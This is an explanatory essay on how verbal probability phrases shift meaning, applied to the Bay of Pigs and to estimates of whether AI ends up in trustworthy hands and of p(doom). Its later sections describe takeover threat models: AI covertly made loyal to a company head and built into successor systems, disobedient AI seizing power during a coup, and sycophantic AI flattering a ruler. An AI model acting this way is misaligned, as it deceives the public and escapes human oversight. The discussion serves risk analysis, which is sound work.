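Two phrases can express the same probability and still leave readers with different impressions. If we read that a treatment has "some possibility" of helping, we think about how it might help, but if we read that it is "quite uncertain" that it will help, we think about how it might not. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call this property directionality. A phrase is positive if it draws attention to the event happening and negative if it draws attention to it not happening.

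*Yes, but It Is Uncertain* (1995) tested whether probability phrases are positive or negative by asking people to give reasons for statements that contained them. People asked why a tennis player has a chance of winning mention her strengths, while people asked why it is uncertain that she will win mention her opponent's. They rarely give both kinds of reason unless the statement puts the chance at fifty-fifty. Even a phrase for a low probability can be positive, as "a slight possibility" is. Another test is to add "very", which raises the probability conveyed by a positive phrase such as "likely" and lowers the probability conveyed by a negative one such as "uncertain".

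Directionality can change decisions. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, described a woman called Marianne who was considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Each participant read one description of how likely the treatment was to help.

| Description of the treatment's chances | Share who would recommend it |
|---|---|
| "Some possibility" that it helps | Nearly all |
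| A number | 58% |
| "Quite uncertain" whether it helps | About a third |

People took both verbal descriptions to mean a probability of about 30 to 35%, so the difference in advice came mostly from the wording. The advice from people who saw a number fell in between.

Speakers also choose positive or negative phrases to suit the conversation. In *Is Guilt "Likely" or "Not Certain"?*, Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert (2010) looked at how people describe a probability that has just changed. People typically call an event "probable" when its probability has risen from 30% to 60%, but "not certain" when it has fallen from 90% to 60%. They also prefer negative phrases when answering someone who has put the chances too high, and positive ones when the other person has put them too low.

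"Good odds" and "decent odds" are both positive, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the direction of the judgment. The questioner's shortened quotation may have changed it, though, because it left out Herd's reservation, which is a reason to think about failure. A reader who saw only the quotation got the encouraging half of a mixed judgment, and this omission may matter more than the change of adjective.

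The questioner wrote that they were not sure Herd's argument worked. This describes their own belief, whereas "odds" presents the uncertainty as a feature of the world. Løhre and Teigen (2016), in *There Is a 60% Probability, but I Am 70% Certain*, found that people give different numbers for the same event depending on which way they express uncertainty. They might say that they are 70% certain a candidate will win, but also that it is 60% certain the candidate will win. So if we converted the questioner's doubt into a percentage and compared it with Herd's odds, part of any difference might come from the phrasing.

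### Severity and tact

Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people to put numbers on probability words in predictions about medical conditions that varied in how common and how serious they were. People gave the same word a higher number if the condition was common, which is reasonable, since they were combining the word with what they already knew. They also gave it a higher number if the condition was serious, once Weber and Hilton allowed for serious conditions being rarer.

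Severe events tend to be rare, so the effects of severity and rarity are hard to separate statistically. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, avoided the problem by changing how bad an event was without changing how common it was. In three studies, people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome was worse.

One explanation is that readers allow for tact. A doctor who thinks a tumor is probably malignant may say it is "possibly" malignant to soften the news, and patients know that doctors do this. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked people to imagine a doctor telling them that they would possibly develop a condition, which was either insomnia or deafness. People were more inclined to think the doctor was being tactful when the condition was deafness, and those who thought so inferred a higher probability. Among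 people who took "possibly" as sincere doubt, estimates were no higher for deafness than for insomnia.

This explanation treats the effect of severity as part of how listeners ordinarily infer a speaker's intentions. It also means that a patient will underestimate the danger by taking a tactful "possibly" literally, and overestimate it by suspecting tact when the doctor was simply unsure.

These experiments attached the phrase to the bad outcome, while Herd attached his to the good one, so the effect, if it carries over, should run the other way. A reader who suspected him of breaking bad news gently would take "decent odds" of trustworthy hands to mean a lower number, perhaps 40%. He opened his reply by wishing the odds were better, which might encourage that suspicion. But he was blunt about dictators and voters in the same reply, so there is little reason to think he was sparing anyone's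 feelings about this number.

Tact is a more likely influence. "We may be in agreement" is a friendly thing to write to someone who has just questioned your argument, and people write it with less evidence than they would need to bet on it.

### Paraphrase and the Bay of Pigs

Repeated paraphrasing can shift an estimate without any new evidence, even if each paraphrase is reasonable. For example, "fair chance" could become "reasonable chance", then "pretty good chance", then "good chance". By the older survey averages, no step is larger than 11 points, but the three together add 21.

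A verbal estimate can seem stronger when a second person repeats it. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2021), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found that if two financial analysts both say a stock is "rather likely" to make money, people conclude that it is "quite likely" to. That is sensible if the analysts have separate evidence, but a mistake if one is quoting the other.

The popular story of the Bay of Pigs, in which Kennedy misread "fair chance", leaves out a lot. On February 3, 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara their evaluation of the CIA's plan to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing a force of exiles. They approved of the landing site and thought the assault should succeed against light opposition, but they called the logistics "marginal at best". They also expected the Cuban army to crush the beachhead eventually unless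 there was a popular uprising or more troops arrived. Despite these shortcomings, they concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

Brigadier General David Gray wrote the report. The historian Peter Wyden interviewed him for a 1979 book on the invasion, which is cited in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). According to Gray, the Chiefs had agreed among themselves on a probability of about 30% and expected readers to take "a fair chance" as "not too good". Jeffrey Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, likens this sense of "fair" to a C grade on a test. In 1977, Gray was still troubled that he hadn't insisted on figures.

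The 25% in *Vague verbiage in forecasting* comes from a retelling in the book *Superforecasting*. Three in ten is better supported because it comes from an interview with Gray. But it rests on his memory alone, about 16 years after the event, when everyone knew the plan had failed.

McNamara recalled taking the phrase much as Gray meant it. He knew that the Chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work, but believed the United States would get no better opportunity. But when David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, was later asked how he had interpreted "fair chance", he replied that the plan "should have accomplished the mission". President Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan. As Friedman describes it, the phrase let officials hold almost any view of the plan and believe that the military shared it.

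Two weeks after the Chiefs' evaluation, the CIA's head of covert operations, Richard Bissell, wrote a paper in favor of the landing (an annex to the CIA's *Inspector General's Survey of Cuban Operation*). He quoted the Chiefs' phrase "a fair chance" accurately, but concluded that the exile force had "a good chance" of overthrowing Castro or at least causing a damaging civil war.

Bissell's "good" was the CIA's own judgment, and it covered a broader event than the "fair" a few pages earlier. Suppose he gave Castro's overthrow a 30% chance, as the Chiefs did, and a civil war without an overthrow another 40%. The chance of one or the other would be 70%, which is what most of Wark's respondents meant by "good chance", so both phrases would be accurate. But a busy reader may remember "a good chance of overthrowing Castro" and forget the civil war.

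Another of Bissell's paraphrases is harder to defend. He reported the Chiefs as concluding that, if the landing didn't bring down Castro, there was "every likelihood" that it could establish a powerful guerrilla force. The Chiefs themselves had concluded only that a landing that fell short "could contribute to the eventual overthrow" of the regime. The board of inquiry that Kennedy set up after the invasion found that he and his senior officials had been "greatly influenced" by the belief that the force could turn to guerrilla warfare if it lost the beachhead.

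The popular story also leaves out that the Chiefs were assessing a different landing. Their "fair chance" referred to one near the port of Trinidad, about 100 miles east of the Bay of Pigs, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*. Kennedy thought that plan made American involvement too obvious, and in mid-March the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs. The Chiefs considered the new plan feasible but less promising. If they had given Trinidad 30%, they should have given the Bay of Pigs less. Anyone who still relied on "a fair chance" by then was applying the estimate for one landing to another, and agreeing on what "fair" meant would not have prevented that.

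Kennedy's decision rested on more than one phrase. Piero Gleijeses (1995), in *Ships in the Night*, blames a much broader misunderstanding, in which the CIA and the White House each assumed that they understood each other. The State Department summary attributes Kennedy's final confidence largely to a telegram that arrived four days before the landing. Colonel Jack Hawkins, the main military adviser to the exile brigade, wrote in it that his confidence in the force had grown. A figure of 30% in the February report might have made Kennedy more cautious at the time, but in April he would still have had a recent, enthusiastic message from an officer who had just seen the troops.

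## How likely trustworthy control of AI is, and what counts as trustworthy

An estimate of the odds that AI ends up in trustworthy hands is only as clear as the speaker's definition of "trustworthy hands." The phrase refers to holders of power over AI who would use it well, by a standard each speaker has to specify. The speaker also has to decide who the holders are, how good they must be, how long they must stay that way, and whether the AI does what they tell it. These decisions can change the estimate by far more than the difference between "good" and "decent" odds.

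### What an estimate has to specify

"Hands" might mean one person, a small group, a government or most of humanity. Tom Davidson, who studies AI and the concentration of power at the research organization Forethought, thinks the number of rulers matters a lot. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he argued that ten rulers would be better than one because they would hold more varied moral views and have to compromise, and because the route to power would select a little less strongly for psychopaths. He still thought ten would be very bad and a hundred pretty bad. Herd agrees that a small group sharing one AI is probably safer than a single ruler, but he is more afraid of several groups that each have their own AI.

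"The government" could mean several things too. An AI that obeys the US government might obey the president, or it might obey the law and refuse the president's unlawful orders. In another interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson said the spirit of the US Constitution clearly forbids a robot army that does whatever the president says, but he wasn't confident that the text does, since its framers never considered robots.

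Wide control doesn't guarantee good control either. One LessWrong commenter who distrusted governments and the heads of AI companies also distrusted voters, because a majority might use an obedient AI to "cure" an unpopular minority. Davidson's preferred solution relies less on anyone's character. He wants the AIs that run governments, companies and armies to follow the law and report suspicious orders, so that no single person could misuse them. Someone with this solution in mind is estimating whether such safeguards will hold, rather than whether a person will be kind, as Herd was.

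Standards for how good the people in control must be vary just as much. Herd's 2024 standard was only that they have more empathy than sadism. Under a stricter standard, they must be fit to hold power that nobody can check, and under a still stricter one, nobody is fit to hold such power. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, warns that a few people with a huge AI workforce could take over existing institutions or make them irrelevant by amassing wealth. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a future in which elections continue and voters keep getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Those oligarchs might be decent by Herd's standard, but they would no longer be accountable, even though there was no coup and nobody went hungry.

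The length of time matters because AI could make a regime last. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to store a detailed set of values without errors and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years. The paper leaves open whether anyone would want to do so. If a regime could last that long, its first decade may be a poor guide to its whole rule. Suppose that trustworthy holders have a 1% chance per decade of turning bad or losing power to someone bad, and that nobody can undo the change. Power then has a 99% chance of staying in trustworthy hands for a decade, but a 37% chance of staying there for a thousand years (0.99^100).

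Finally, the AI may not obey. Take someone who thinks there is a 95% chance of a good outcome if superintelligence obeys one ruler, but only a 50% chance that it will obey anybody, and who counts disobedient AI as a failure:

P(obeys and good outcome) = 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475

This person can truthfully say both "95%" and "47.5%" in the same conversation. Almost all of their pessimism is about engineering. A listener who hears only "95%" will mistake them for an optimist, and one who hears only "47.5%" will wrongly think they expect the worst of people.

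### Herd's case for a generous ruler

In 2026 Herd set out his view at length in a written debate with another LessWrong user, cousin_it, about how risky it would be if powerful AI obeyed one person or a few. They exchanged private drafts for about ten rounds, each strengthening his statement against the other's, until both agreed to stop.

The core of Herd's case is about cost. A ruler will help others if

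weight on others' wellbeing × benefit to them > cost to the ruler

Most people put some weight on the wellbeing of strangers, but not much. Herd's historical example is the Russian nobility in the last decades of serfdom, a period he admits he knows only from asking AI models about it. On his account, the nobles were mostly selfish and only rarely sadistic, and freeing their serfs would have ruined them. To use invented numbers, suppose a noble gives his serfs' wellbeing a weight of 0.01. If freeing them would bring them 20,000 units of benefit and make him lose 1,000, he will refuse, because he values their benefit at only 200. If a superintelligence could provide the same benefit and he would lose only one unit, he would agree at once, without having become a better person. A ruler with such an AI would only have to tell it to make people's lives better, then choose among its suggestions.

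Herd adds that secure power removes most motives for cruelty. Kings and dictators could lose everything if they fell, and many faced death or torture for themselves and their families. They also needed their subjects' labor and feared their revolt. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would need neither labor nor repression. Herd therefore thinks that power "probably purifies" once it is secure, and that the saying "power corrupts" describes the competition for it.

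Herd also blames ignorance for much of the suffering under dictatorships. For example, a Soviet party chief in Ryazan promised Khrushchev that he would triple the region's meat production. He met the target by slaughtering so many animals that output collapsed in the following years, and then killed himself. An honest and extremely competent adviser would have told Khrushchev the truth. Herd expects that such an adviser, along with criticism from other people, would improve a ruler's beliefs and eventually his values over decades or centuries. He thinks most people would rather be remembered as a great hero than as a great villain if both were equally easy.

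The claim about cost is the strongest part of the argument because it requires so little of human nature. But if generosity would use almost none of a ruler's wealth, neither would cruelty. Slight goodwill would then be enough for a ruler to make billions of people rich, and slight ill will would be enough for the ruler to torment them. The outcome depends heavily on which of the two the ruler has, which is why Herd's standard is the balance of empathy over sadism.

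Herd's numbers look much the same in 2024 and 2026, but they measure different things.

| When | Herd's figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 90–99% | Share of humanity who, he hoped, would eventually make the world vastly better with their own AGI |
| 2026 | 90–99% | Chance of a good or very good outcome if one powerful person controls superintelligence for as long as they want |
| 2026 | 1–10% | Chance that the person is truly horrible, among those most likely to gain control |

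The two figures from 2026 concern people who might get the power, so they already allow for some difference between those people and the general public. They also add up to 100%, which leaves almost no probability for a future that is merely dull or disappointing. Herd considered such futures, including a universe of suburbs and an Earth frozen in conservative tradition, but doubted that anyone would choose one and never change their mind. He stressed that he was very uncertain and that hardly anyone had analyzed the question.

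In a 2026 discussion, Herd wrote that sociopaths seem overrepresented in positions of power, but that "we've got pretty good odds" of minimally good people ending up in charge of superintelligence. He guessed that even a technology executive whom he wouldn't trust with his lunch money would probably produce a very good future. The questioner's 2024 paraphrase fits these later comments rather well. It may still have been inaccurate in 2024, since Herd's view may have changed, but the fit suggests that he never distinguished sharply between "good" and "decent".

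Herd does not want one person to rule. He would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until people understand it better, and he called the chance of a sadistic ruler too high for comfort. But he thinks, as he told the questioner in 2024, that a single holder is less dangerous than many. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he compared a world with many self-improving AGIs to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each holder would do best if everyone stayed peaceful, but whoever attacks first probably wins. The worst person would tend to strike first, because they would hesitate least to hide an AI, build a robot army and risk mass destruction.

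If each holder has a 1% chance of being vicious, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is vicious is:

- 1 holder: 1%
- 10 holders: 9.6%
- 100 holders: 63%

This calculation supports Herd only if one vicious holder is enough to ruin everything. cousin_it disputed that one would be enough, because everyone else's technology would advance too. If someone created a virus in a basement, someone else's AI could find a cure, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. Herd answered that defense would have to win in every kind of conflict, including kinds that nobody has invented yet. Either position seems hard to prove for weapons that don't exist.

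### The case against trusting a ruler

Herd's opponent in the debate argued that people with less power to resist have usually been treated worse. His best example is King Leopold II of Belgium, who was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. Because the same man ruled both peoples, his character can't explain the difference, as it might in a comparison between two rulers.

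Herd replied that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with superintelligence would not need to extract from anyone. The objection already included a counterexample to this reply: the early United States did not need Native Americans' labor, yet they fared terribly. Herd answered that the settlers wanted their land, so this was also a conflict over resources.

That seems a good answer to the historical examples, but cousin_it also raised a worry that does not depend on scarcity. A ruler rich enough to provide for his favorite creatures might not choose us. He could design new creatures he liked better, or keep some people and discard the rest. He might also be both generous and dogmatic, and use his power to "convert" gay people or remake everyone according to an ideology. Such a ruler would believe he had more empathy than sadism, and abundance would only make his project easier. Herd lists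 strange or bad goals as a risk, but he expects reflection and good advice to correct most of them over time.

How much the advice helps depends on whether the ruler wants to hear it. cousin_it pointed out that rulers have always liked yes-men and would want a yes-man AI. Herd thought that a superintelligence would flatter its owner only on request, and that a ruler would find it hard to forget having made the request. Davidson was less hopeful in his Cognitive Revolution interview. He doubted that Donald Trump would give up tariffs just because a very smart AI told him they were harmful, since many smart people had already told him so and he could have his AI agree with him. Herd conceded part of this in a footnote, where he wrote that people's tendency to avoid anyone who asks emotionally difficult questions will also lead them to tell their AI to be sycophantic.

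A reader of the debate raised a different objection, that comfort breeds complacency. The reader argued that moral progress tends to come from hardship and from events people didn't choose, and that a ruler who can have any pleasure on demand would meet neither. The reader compared this ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and never faces a challenge they didn't request. We wouldn't expect that child to grow into a wise adult, and the reader saw no more reason to expect a ruler in the same position to become wise.

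The same reader suspected that Herd pictures the ruler as having some small, constant chance each day of asking the AI for the wish that leads to a glorious future. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per day, the ruler has a 97% chance of making the wish within a century, which would explain Herd's confidence that time is on our side. But on any day the ruler might instead make some other irreversible request, such as a change to his own mind that leaves him with no interest in the first wish. If the daily chance of the good wish is a and that of the bad one is b, the chance that the good wish comes first is:

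a / (a + b)

When the two are equally likely, this is 50%, however long the ruler lives. Waiting makes it more certain that one of the wishes happens, but doesn't change the odds that it is the good one. So Herd needs a reason other than a long reign to think that a is much larger than b.

He replied that he doesn't expect anyone to change their values. Most people feel more goodwill than ill will, he wrote, and ordinary values "applied with great power and intelligence" would do a lot of good. This is easier to defend than the claim that power makes people better, but it is a different argument, because it makes the outcome depend almost entirely on who becomes ruler. A ruler's initial character would matter less if the argument relied on him improving over the centuries.

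Another commenter thought that a dictator who is safe from harm would still want admiration, and would shape the culture to get it. Herd agreed that this was a concern, but argued that the simplest way to win people's approval is to give them what they want. The ruler could also have the AI make everyone think highly of him, which Herd said need not be very harmful in itself. Many people would consider that a horrifying violation, and would not say such a world was in trustworthy hands. In the longer version of his case, Herd wrote that controlling people's thinking directly seems obviously evil and that he doesn't expect basically good rulers to do it. Still, a comparison between his estimate and another depends on whether a future with enforced admiration counts as good.

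Herd's position in the debate over wealth depended on his expectation that superintelligence and self-replicating factories will make the economy so large that even 1% of it would give everyone more than people have ever had. He said that without this expectation, he would agree that the leaders would keep nearly everything. His opponent thinks rival powers would use up any amount of wealth competing with each other, and that those who spent the least on ordinary people would win. The opponent also cites present-day homelessness, much of which would be easy to prevent, as evidence of how little goodwill people have. Herd later thought that they had mostly made separate points rather than disagreed.

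### Malevolent people and the route to power

Herd guessed that malevolent people, who would fail even his low standard, make up less than 1% of humanity, perhaps much less. Research on psychopathy, a personality pattern that combines callousness, manipulation and impulsiveness, gives similar figures when it uses strict criteria. Coid, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathic Traits in the Household Population of Great Britain*, interviewed a sample of the public and classed 0.6% as psychopathic. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies from several countries and found a rate of 4.5% overall, but only 1.2% in studies that used the standard clinical checklist.

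Sadism fits Herd's standard better than psychopathy does, because someone can be indifferent to others without wishing them harm. Herd believes that even most psychopaths have more goodwill than ill will. But sadism has no agreed cut-off, and mild forms seem fairly common. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), Buckels, Jones and Paulhus offered people a choice of unpleasant tasks, such as cleaning toilets, putting a hand in ice water or dropping live bugs into a grinder. About a quarter chose to kill the bugs (a hidden barrier kept them safe), and these people scored highest on a questionnaire about sadism. Nobody knows whether such a person would torment humanity.

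Psychopathic traits appear to be more common among leaders, but the evidence is patchy. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) assessed 203 managers and executives whose companies had picked them for development programs. About 4% scored above the usual threshold for psychopathy, roughly three times the 1.2% for the general public, but the sample was neither large nor random. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined many studies and found only a weak tendency for people with psychopathic traits to become leaders.

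Even a moderate advantage in reaching power can make malevolent holders much more common than malevolent people. The calculation uses the odds form from the start of the discussion:

odds that a holder is malevolent = odds that a person is malevolent × selection factor

The selection factor is how many times more likely a malevolent person is to gain power than anyone else. If 1% of people are malevolent, the odds that a random person is malevolent are 1 to 99. A selection factor of ten raises those odds to 10 to 99 among people who gain power, so about 9% of them are malevolent.

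| Malevolent share of the population | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 9.2% | 23% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 61% |

Herd's figures fit in this table. He put malevolent people at under 1% of humanity and truly horrible people at 1 to 10% of those most likely to control advanced AI. With a base rate just under 1%, the top of his range implies a selection factor of about ten or slightly more. Someone who believes that each stage of a political career doubles a ruthless person's relative chances would reach a factor of 32 after five stages. They would think Herd's range too low even if they fully agreed with him about human nature and about what a malevolent ruler would do.

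Executives are a poor guide to the size of the selection factor for someone who takes over a country or the world. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, points out that we shouldn't picture an average person in charge, but the kind of person who would actually seize power. He expects such people to be self-obsessed and to have the "dark triad" traits of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a manipulative approach to others). His argument applies less to someone who receives control of AI legally, through an election or an appointment, so the selection factor depends on how someone gains power as well as how much they gain.

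There is some reason for optimism about who would gain power. One LessWrong commenter suggested that a takeover with AI might depend more on technical foresight than on a will to dominate people, which would weaken the selection for dark traits. Herd added that people often gain power because others find them cooperative and trustworthy. But a talented manipulator also seems trustworthy while it is useful to him.

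Experiments on how power changes people give Herd limited support. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015), leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers. They could take more for themselves by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off, and they did so more often when they had more followers and more options. Honest people behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found that power made people more selfish if being a moral person mattered little to them, and less selfish if it mattered a lot.

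Herd can reply that the leaders in the first experiment paid for their generosity out of their own earnings, so they faced the kind of conflict that superintelligence would remove. That's a fair point, and it also applies to nearly all of history. But it means that nobody has tested his claim about secure power, or is likely to test it in a laboratory.

### Coups with the help of AI

Herd's figures apply to a case where somebody already holds the power. Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought ask how a person might get it. *AI-enabled coups*, which summarizes their report, starts by noting that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can stall, and workers can strike. AI that replaces these people would remove that check, and the report describes three ways a small group could exploit this.

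A leader could openly make AI systems loyal to himself. For example, a president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers are supposed to. Davidson told AXRP that this could be enough by itself. The president would not need a brilliant strategy and might never have to fire on anyone. He could ignore the courts a little more each year and send robots to clear the streets when people protested.

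The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might have his AI workers design the next generation of AI to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until AIs loyal to him ran the army's weapons. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons. According to the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, leaders of AI projects and military officials.

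In an interview with Cognitive Revolution, Davidson said the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years was high, and guessed "10% or something". Without AI, he would put the risk of a coup at around 2%. He gave no figure for the next five years but wouldn't rule a coup out, because AI might soon automate its own research. The danger could then emerge and its outcome be settled within a single presidential term, before voters could react.

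A 10% chance of losing American democracy is surely high, but the students and doctors whom Berry and colleagues tested would have taken "high risk" to mean a chance four or five times as large. Other writers use words that are even harder to convert into probabilities. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), by the team behind the *AI 2027* scenarios, calls it "all-too-plausible" that a chief executive becomes the effective dictator of the world. The phrase describes the possibility as serious and unwelcome but gives little idea of how probable it is.

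Davidson and Herd agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Davidson accepts that people with dark traits often harm others as a means to an end, and that a world leader surrounded by abundance would have less reason to do so. He still leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, because people are more likely to harm others out of vengeance or sadism, and to make enormous mistakes. He also expects AI systems to have broadly humane values even if they seize power, which Herd does not count on. So they disagree partly about AI, not only about the character of rulers.

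Whether the AI obeys also affects what we should infer from a coup. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* noted that if human takeover were a tenth as bad as AI takeover, and prevented it, a coup might be the best thing that could happen. If AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, human takeover would destroy 10% of it, and AI takeover has a 30% chance of happening without a coup, the expected loss is 30% of the future's value without a coup and 10% with one.

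The reply was that this treats coups as if they happened at random. A plotter has to trust AI with enormous power while most people oppose him, which gives a disobedient AI an excellent opportunity to take power itself. If the AI still hands power to the plotter, it was probably obedient all along, and the risk of AI takeover was already low. In that case, the coup mostly replaced a future in which nobody took over. News of a successful coup should therefore make us more confident that AI obeys the people who control it, but less confident that those people are trustworthy.

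Davidson's 10% estimate covers coups in one country over 30 years, so it does not imply a 90% chance that AI ends up in trustworthy hands. The other 90% includes futures in which AI obeys nobody, another country's dictator gets it first, or Hadshar's oligarchs take control legally. Herd, meanwhile, would expect many of the coups in the 10% to end well. A person could therefore accept Davidson's figure and still give almost any answer to the question Herd and his questioner were discussing.

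## Why estimates of AI catastrophe answer different questions

Whether AI ends up in trustworthy hands is one part of a larger question, whether AI will lead to catastrophe. People often answer the larger question with a single percentage, called p(doom). But "doom," like "trustworthy," has no agreed meaning. From the percentage alone, readers can't tell what catastrophe the person means, when it would have to happen, whether the person assumes that someone builds very capable AI, or whether they have already allowed for efforts to prevent the disaster.

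Answers from the newest large panel of forecasters show how much these details matter. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

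| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The highest figure is 125 times the lowest, although the catastrophe is the same in every cell. An overall estimate also depends on how likely each scenario is. If these were the only two scenarios, someone who accepted the whole table and gave rapid progress a 25% chance would put the risk by 2100 at:

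0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

Someone who gave rapid progress a 75% chance would get 8%. They would disagree about how fast AI will improve, and about nothing else.

Lowering the threshold for what counts as a disaster changes the estimate even more. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Depending on the definition it used, a newspaper could truthfully report that experts expect an AI disaster by 2050 or that they consider one unlikely.

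*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance each of catastrophic results within five years if business continues as usual. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* explains that "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would therefore qualify. The LEAP experts gave an event of at least the smaller size they considered roughly a 16% chance by 2031, so the two groups may not be far apart, even though the survey may seem to contradict the table.

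### What counts as doom

The definition of p(doom) can change within a page. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes it in the main text as the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, and in a footnote as the probability of any "existentially catastrophic" outcome. The footnote's definition is broader, because a catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's prospects is existential even if people survive it.

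People who expect the same events can give very different values of p(doom) if they define "doom" differently. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one user put p(doom) in the single digits if "doom" meant that AI suddenly takes over and quickly kills everyone. The user thought it most likely that competition would push people to give AI almost every job, including management, until AI effectively controlled the world and people lived comfortably on welfare payments. Another user replied that even slight flaws in the AI's values could then destroy nearly all of the future's worth, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

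Lists of famous people's estimates hide such differences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10 to 25%, though it warns that definitions of doom vary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes similar figures in context. Bengio's was for AI that "turns out catastrophic" and Amodei's was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and neither mentioned extinction. Lists can also drop caveats. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) noted that Holden Karnofsky's 50% answered "a somewhat related question", but *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives his 50% without that note.

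### A line at 20% of the future's value

A market on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, used a more exact standard. Traders had to assume that AGI would have an "okay" outcome and bet on the reason. An outcome counted as okay if the future achieved at least 20% of the value it could have had.

The traders' prices don't show anyone's p(doom), because the prices are conditional on an okay outcome. At one point, traders expected about 12% of okay futures to come about because AI improved so gradually that people could solve each problem before it became critical. If they also thought only a third of all futures would be okay, the chance of a future that was okay for this reason would be about 4%.

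Several readers on LessWrong objected to the 20% line. Most of the value the market's author had in mind lies in distant galaxies that humanity might one day settle. If a few billion galaxies are within reach and AI left people only 0.00002% of them, people would still have hundreds, which one reader expected would feel great. Another thought it disingenuous to argue that AI will almost certainly turn out badly while counting "hundreds of galaxies of humans" as a bad outcome. The market's author admitted that the line was "arbitrary and personal".

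Others defended it, arguing that if value is proportional to the number of galaxies, a future with 20% of the reachable universe is a million times better than one with 0.00002%, and the two only seem alike because we can't imagine either. But value may not be proportional to the number of galaxies. One reader felt that humanity would lose more by going from a millionth of the reachable universe to extinction than by going from a fifth to a millionth. Which view we choose depends partly on whether we ask how people alive now would feel about the future or add up the welfare of everyone who might ever live.

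The 20% line may suit someone deciding what to work on, but it is a poor basis for a public p(doom). Most people who hear that doom is 90% likely will think of death, and would be very surprised to learn that the figure includes futures in which a rich civilization spreads over hundreds of galaxies.

A threshold based on value alone would also count as okay some futures that most people would call doom. One LessWrong writer guessed that an AI species that killed us all, but had values close to ours and settled the universe, might achieve 70% of the possible value. The market excluded such futures by also requiring that people alive today be spared, except in one answer. If civilization collapses before anyone builds AGI and a wiser civilization replaces it, the outcome counts as okay "even if many current humans die".

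### Deadlines and prevention

An estimate's time frame can change within a single news story. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% "within the next decade", according to the main text of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The article's summary gives the period as "this decade", which had only three or four years left, and attributes the estimate to Anthropic's safety researchers in general. If the risk is spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years is about 3 or 4% over the rest of this decade.

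Assumptions about prevention can change an estimate just as much. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey of people who work on AI safety and governance. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 50 years was about 5%, but it was about 25% if nobody makes a directed effort to prevent one. Two people who accept both estimates might still quote different ones, the 25% to call for action or the 5% to call for calm.

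An estimate that allows for prevention is partly a forecast of how people will respond to warnings. If governments believe a frightening estimate and act on it, the risk may fall.

### Christiano's list of 2023

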